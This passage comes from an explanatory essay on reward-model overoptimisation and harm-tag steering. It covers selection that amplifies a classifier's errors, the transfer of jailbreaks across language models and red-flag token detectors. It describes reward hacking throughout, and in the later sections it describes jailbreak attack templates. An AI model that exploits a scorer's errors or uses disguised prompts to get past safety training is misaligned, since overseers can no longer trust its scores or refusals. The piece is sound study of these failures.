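The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the output from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the responses are no better than with no selection. The team chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for values up to 60,000. Overoptimisation was less severe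 with larger reward models and with those trained on more comparisons.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from its examples that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when the extra length no longer helps.

The KL divergence also gives a rough idea of how gentle a tag is. For a classifier with fixed verdicts, it equals ln(1/P(good)), which is about 0.02 for the invented corpus, 2.3 for the hostile prompt and 4.6 for a tag on the best-scoring 1%. Best-of-60,000 reaches about 10. The comparison is rough because, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn, different methods use up KL divergence at very different rates. Best-of-n also has an amplification limit, since drawing n responses can make a text at most n times as frequent. By that measure, a tag on the best-scoring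 1% is as strong as best-of-100.

### Overoptimization since 2022

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 responses. The largest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data makes a scorer safer to optimise against, but slowly. In the simplest case of their theory, 500 times as much data raises the largest achievable gain by only about 37%.

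The size of the language model seems to matter less than the quality of the scorer, though the evidence is thin. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested only two sizes and found almost the same gap between the scorer's ratings and the gold scores for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

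That result concerns direct alignment methods, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. A model can therefore overoptimise even when no scorer grades its new output.

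Like direct alignment, conditional training doesn't grade new output, but its protection comes from its objective. Direct alignment rewards a model for making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and can keep widening that difference. An ideal learner in conditional training stops once it matches the frequencies in the tagged text.

### Selecting over and over

Some software uses the tag to choose among drafts while the model writes. This steers the output more strongly than starting from a good tag, but less strongly than retraining the model to raise a score. Each time SafeBeam discards half of its candidates, a text's share of those remaining can at most double, so over ten rounds it can grow by a factor of up to 1,024.

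Suppose that, for the hostile prompt, the software discards half of a large pool of drafts after each sentence, then refills the pool by extending the remaining drafts, and that each extension is the same kind of text as the draft it continues. Overtly harmful drafts always have the highest warning forecast, so the software discards them first. The table shows how the share of veiled insults in the pool depends on how the model's warning forecast for them compares with its forecast for harmless drafts.

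| Rounds of halving | Lower forecast for insults | Same forecast | Higher forecast for insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 4 | 96% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

For the first three rounds, the forecast for veiled insults makes no difference because the software still has enough overtly harmful text to discard. After that, even a slight difference between the forecasts for veiled insults and harmless text decides the outcome. Selection fills the pool with polite insults if the model has inherited the classifier's quirk of rating polite wording as extra safe, but removes them all if the model has learned enough about harm to rate them slightly worse than harmless text.

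The effects of tags on single sentences can also compound. Suppose software inserts the good tag before each of 100 sentences, and P(good) is 97.6% every time. A 100-sentence text can then become about 11 times as frequent if the classifier passes every sentence. Repeated retraining can have a similar effect. If the best of the five levels in *Quark* held a fifth of the text, one round of generating and retraining could make a text up to five times as frequent, and three rounds could make it up to 125 times as frequent. Taylor's guarantee has the same weakness, since ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

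Gao, Schulman and Hilton list beam search and GeDi-style steering among the kinds of optimisation still to be explored. They also mention Decision Transformers, models that take a desired score as an input, and suggest comparing the score requested with the gold score achieved. A developer could do the same with harm tags by training a model on several levels of tag, requesting each level in turn and having people rate the output. If the classifier's scores kept improving at the best levels while people's ratings got worse, steering by the tag would be selecting for the classifier's errors.

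### Do the classifier's failures carry over to the model?

The calculations for the good tag assume that the model misses exactly what the classifier misses. That is reasonable for misses in the training data, but it may not hold for a disguise that somebody invents after training, because the model was never trained on that disguise with a good tag in front. A new disguise that fools the classifier will fool the model only if both rely on similar features.

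*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect the classifier's blind spots to matter more when its tag is used for steering. The paper studies changes to pictures that are too small for people to notice but make a network misclassify them. Such changes often fool other, separately trained networks too. The paper's explanation is that ordinary data contain *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so different networks learn many of the same non-robust features and can be fooled by the same changes.

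To test whether such features are useful by themselves, the team made tiny changes to each training picture until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that people still recognised as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The labels looked wrong to people, but they matched patterns that the first network used and that also occur in ordinary pictures.

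The experiment shows that a network can learn a classifier's features from labels that look wrong to people, as the tags in the disagreement set do. However, Ilyas and colleagues altered and relabelled the entire training set, whereas the disagreement set is a small part of a tagged corpus. Even a one-letter change is visible in text, so fewer of the classifier's cues may be too subtle for people to notice.

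Even a model that learns the concept of harm might share some of the classifier's weaknesses. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If that holds for text, a model could recognise harm well in ordinary sentences and still miss it in some of the disguised ones that fool the classifier.

Even closely related models differ in their failures, however. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 language models with 1 billion parameters each on 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The models came from 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per mixture. Two copies of each pretrained model then received the same safety training, with the examples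 in a different order for each copy. The team collected 20 responses to every prompt from every model and correlated the rates at which pairs of models failed to refuse.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Different data and different runs | 0.779 |

Even the lowest correlation is high, so prompts that defeat one model tend to defeat the others. The most effective attack varies more. Many of the prompts combined one of 91 attack templates with a harmful request. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 responses by hand and found a similar difference between the two kinds of pair, so errors by the automatic judge probably didn't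 produce the result.

Chang and colleagues compared language models only with each other, and all 150 had a similar design and the same safety training. A harm classifier is usually smaller and learns from different text, so it should share fewer specific failures with a language model. The two are more likely to share broad failures, either because a kind of harm is hard for any model to recognise or because the tags taught the language model to accept it.

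### A model that raises its own warning

*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct claim about shared failures. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models to produce a warning token, which they call a red flag, during harmful responses. The training data was 32 harmful responses to each request in the HarmBench training set, plus 5,000 ordinary requests. One part of the training objective made the token more likely within harmful responses. Two other parts kept the models' output close to the original, both after the token and on ordinary requests.

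The team tested the models on 159 other harmful requests, using several kinds of attack. They counted a defence as successful if the model refused or if the token's probability passed a threshold (0.1% for two models and 1% for the third). The warning also worked in long conversations, although the training data contained only single exchanges. This suggests the models had learned more than where the token appeared in their training examples.

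According to the abstract of Xhonneux and colleagues' paper, the method "reduces correlated failures when combined with a classifier". The paper doesn't report how many attacks got past both a model and a separate classifier, so this is a hypothesis. It is plausible because a chat model can use knowledge that a small classifier lacks. But the harm labels came from benchmark data, so the models couldn't have learned a classifier's errors from its tags. Even a measured reduction would therefore be weak evidence about a model trained on such tags.

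Researchers could measure how often a classifier and a model trained on its tags miss the same harmful texts. Suppose each misses 10% of a collection. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss about 1% of the texts, but if the model has copied the classifier's failures, both will miss the same 10%. An overlap above 1% could also mean that some texts are hard for any system to recognise. To separate the two causes, researchers could train a second model on the same corpus with another classifier's tags. Both models should miss the texts that are hard for any system, while failures inherited from the first classifier should appear mainly in the model trained on its tags.
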